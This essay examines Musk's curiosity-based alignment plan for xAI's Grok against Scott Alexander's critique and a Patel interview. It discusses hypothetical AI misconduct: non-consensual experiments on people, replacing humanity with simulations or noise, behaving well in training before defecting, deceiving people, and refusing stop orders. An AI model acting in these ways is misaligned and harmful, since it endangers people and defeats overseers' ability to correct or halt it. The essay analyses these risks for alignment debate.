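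The company's public descriptions of Grok, its AI model, use similar language. According to ChainCatcher, the prospectus of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, describes Grok as designed to seek truth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes a post in which Musk lists Grok's goals as eternal curiosity about the deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty. These are statements of intent. A model can learn to give true answers without choosing actions in order to learn, so even a very truthful Grok might have no curiosity drive. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an incurious system would not choose to become curious, the designers would have to build the drive in.

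Patel doubted that seeking truth in science would make an AI good in other ways. Scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, he said, but he wouldn't have wanted communist scientists to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He also argued that an AI can't get away with being wrong about physics, because a rocket with a design error will blow up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still deceive people about what it had done.

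### Interesting to whom, and for how long

Scott Alexander sympathizes with Musk's aim but thinks the plan would end badly if it worked. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness. It could make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group.

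He also expects an AI's interest in people to run out. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. Similarly, an AI that had studied human happiness for a thousand years might want to replace people with intelligent lizards. Patel raised a related doubt when he asked Musk why an AI would consider people the most interesting use of their atoms.

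How long people stay interesting to an AI depends partly on how its designers compute the reward for learning. A reward for information gain or learning progress falls towards zero once the AI predicts people as well as anyone could, even if they remain hard to predict. A reward for surprise might last longer, but the AI could earn more of it by watching a machine print random symbols than by watching people. Alexander imagines an AI of this kind that behaves well in training and later replaces humanity with random noise. A reward for rarely visited situations would keep bringing the AI back to people, but also to any rock it had visited as rarely. Nobody has specified the measure that Musk's argument needs, which would rate people above both rocks and noise even after the AI understands them.

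### Experiments on people

Even an AI that stayed interested in people would have reason to interfere with them, because experiments can answer questions that observation can't. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a food additive causes heart disease and starts with even odds. In the town it studies, everyone who eats the additive smokes, and nobody else does. The AI would learn almost nothing by watching, because it couldn't separate the effect of the additive from that of smoking. If it secretly fed the additive to a random half of the town and the result was right nine times in ten, it would gain 0.53 bits of information on average. That measure doesn't account for the lack of consent or any heart attacks the experiment might cause.

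The defence of Musk's view is that a learner has reason to preserve complex living things over dead ones. A living society keeps producing new events, some of which the AI can learn to predict, while there is soon little left to learn from a field of rocks. Destroying the society would be irreversible, so an AI that planned far ahead would count everything it could still have learned from people as a loss, just as an information-seeking agent avoids a trap it expects. This is a good reason to think such an AI would not exterminate people casually, at least early on.

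Curiosity is a much weaker reason to expect that people would live well. The AI could learn a great deal from a few of them. In a study of 10,000 people, the random error in an average is only a hundredth of the variation between individuals, so the other eight billion would add little to what the AI knew about people in general. They would be worth keeping only if it cared about each person's particular life, or about events that need whole countries to produce them. Musk's example of chimpanzee reserves supports this worry because, as Patel noted, people who study chimpanzees haven't helped them spread.

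A curious AI might not need living people. Alexander predicts that a superintelligent and maximally curious AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals as inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Whether the simulations would satisfy its curiosity depends on how well they predict real people. If even simulations that used much more computation kept mispredicting people, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive, though it might still interfere with them.

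### Whether training would produce the right curiosity

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Trainers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. In his example, an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons passes every test of curiosity, but it may have learned to maximize its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. If it became powerful enough, it could do that most reliably by emptying the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate its picture of the world.

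He accepts that every company's plan faces this difficulty, but thinks Musk's plan for xAI makes it worse. Developers can test an obedient AI on everyday office work and correct its faults while it is still weak, but it's less clear what everyday work a maximally curious AI would do. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Musk could order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI built with curiosity as its basic goal would have no reason to obey.

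Musk worries that training an AI to be good could flip its values and produce an evil one. Alexander thinks this doesn't favour curiosity, because training an AI to be curious should then risk producing one that hates interesting things and prefers moon dust to cities. He also sees little evidence that such flips happen.

Musk told Patel that developers need very good ways to look inside an AI and trace the source of a mistake or an attempt at deception, and that xAI was working on such tools. This is a partial answer, because developers could use the tools to check which goal the training had produced. But the plan then depends on tools that would be just as useful for checking an obedient AI.

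### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could test some of this disagreement by building a simulated town with residents, rocks and a machine that prints random symbols, then adding agents rewarded only for learning. Each agent could watch the residents, question them, confine them, remove them, or replace them with copies that need fewer resources. The researchers would try several measures of learning and let the agents run until they had little left to discover.

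If most of the agents confined the residents or replaced them once learning slowed down, Musk's supporters should become less confident that interest leads to good treatment. If the agents left the residents free and unharmed by several measures, even when interfering would have taught them more, Alexander's predictions would look weaker. But an agent might leave the residents alone only because it hadn't worked out how to use them, so the researchers would first have to show that it could plan the harmful experiments and predict what it would learn from them.

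Alexander would have less reason to doubt training if developers could predict what a network would be curious about, and those predictions held up in situations unlike its training. His preference for obedience could also be wrong. It relies on the people giving orders to say "stop" at the right time, and on many people having such systems, so that no single owner dominates. If obedient AI systems mostly helped a few owners control everyone else, Musk would have a better case for giving an AI a goal of its own, though he would still have to show that curiosity was the right one.
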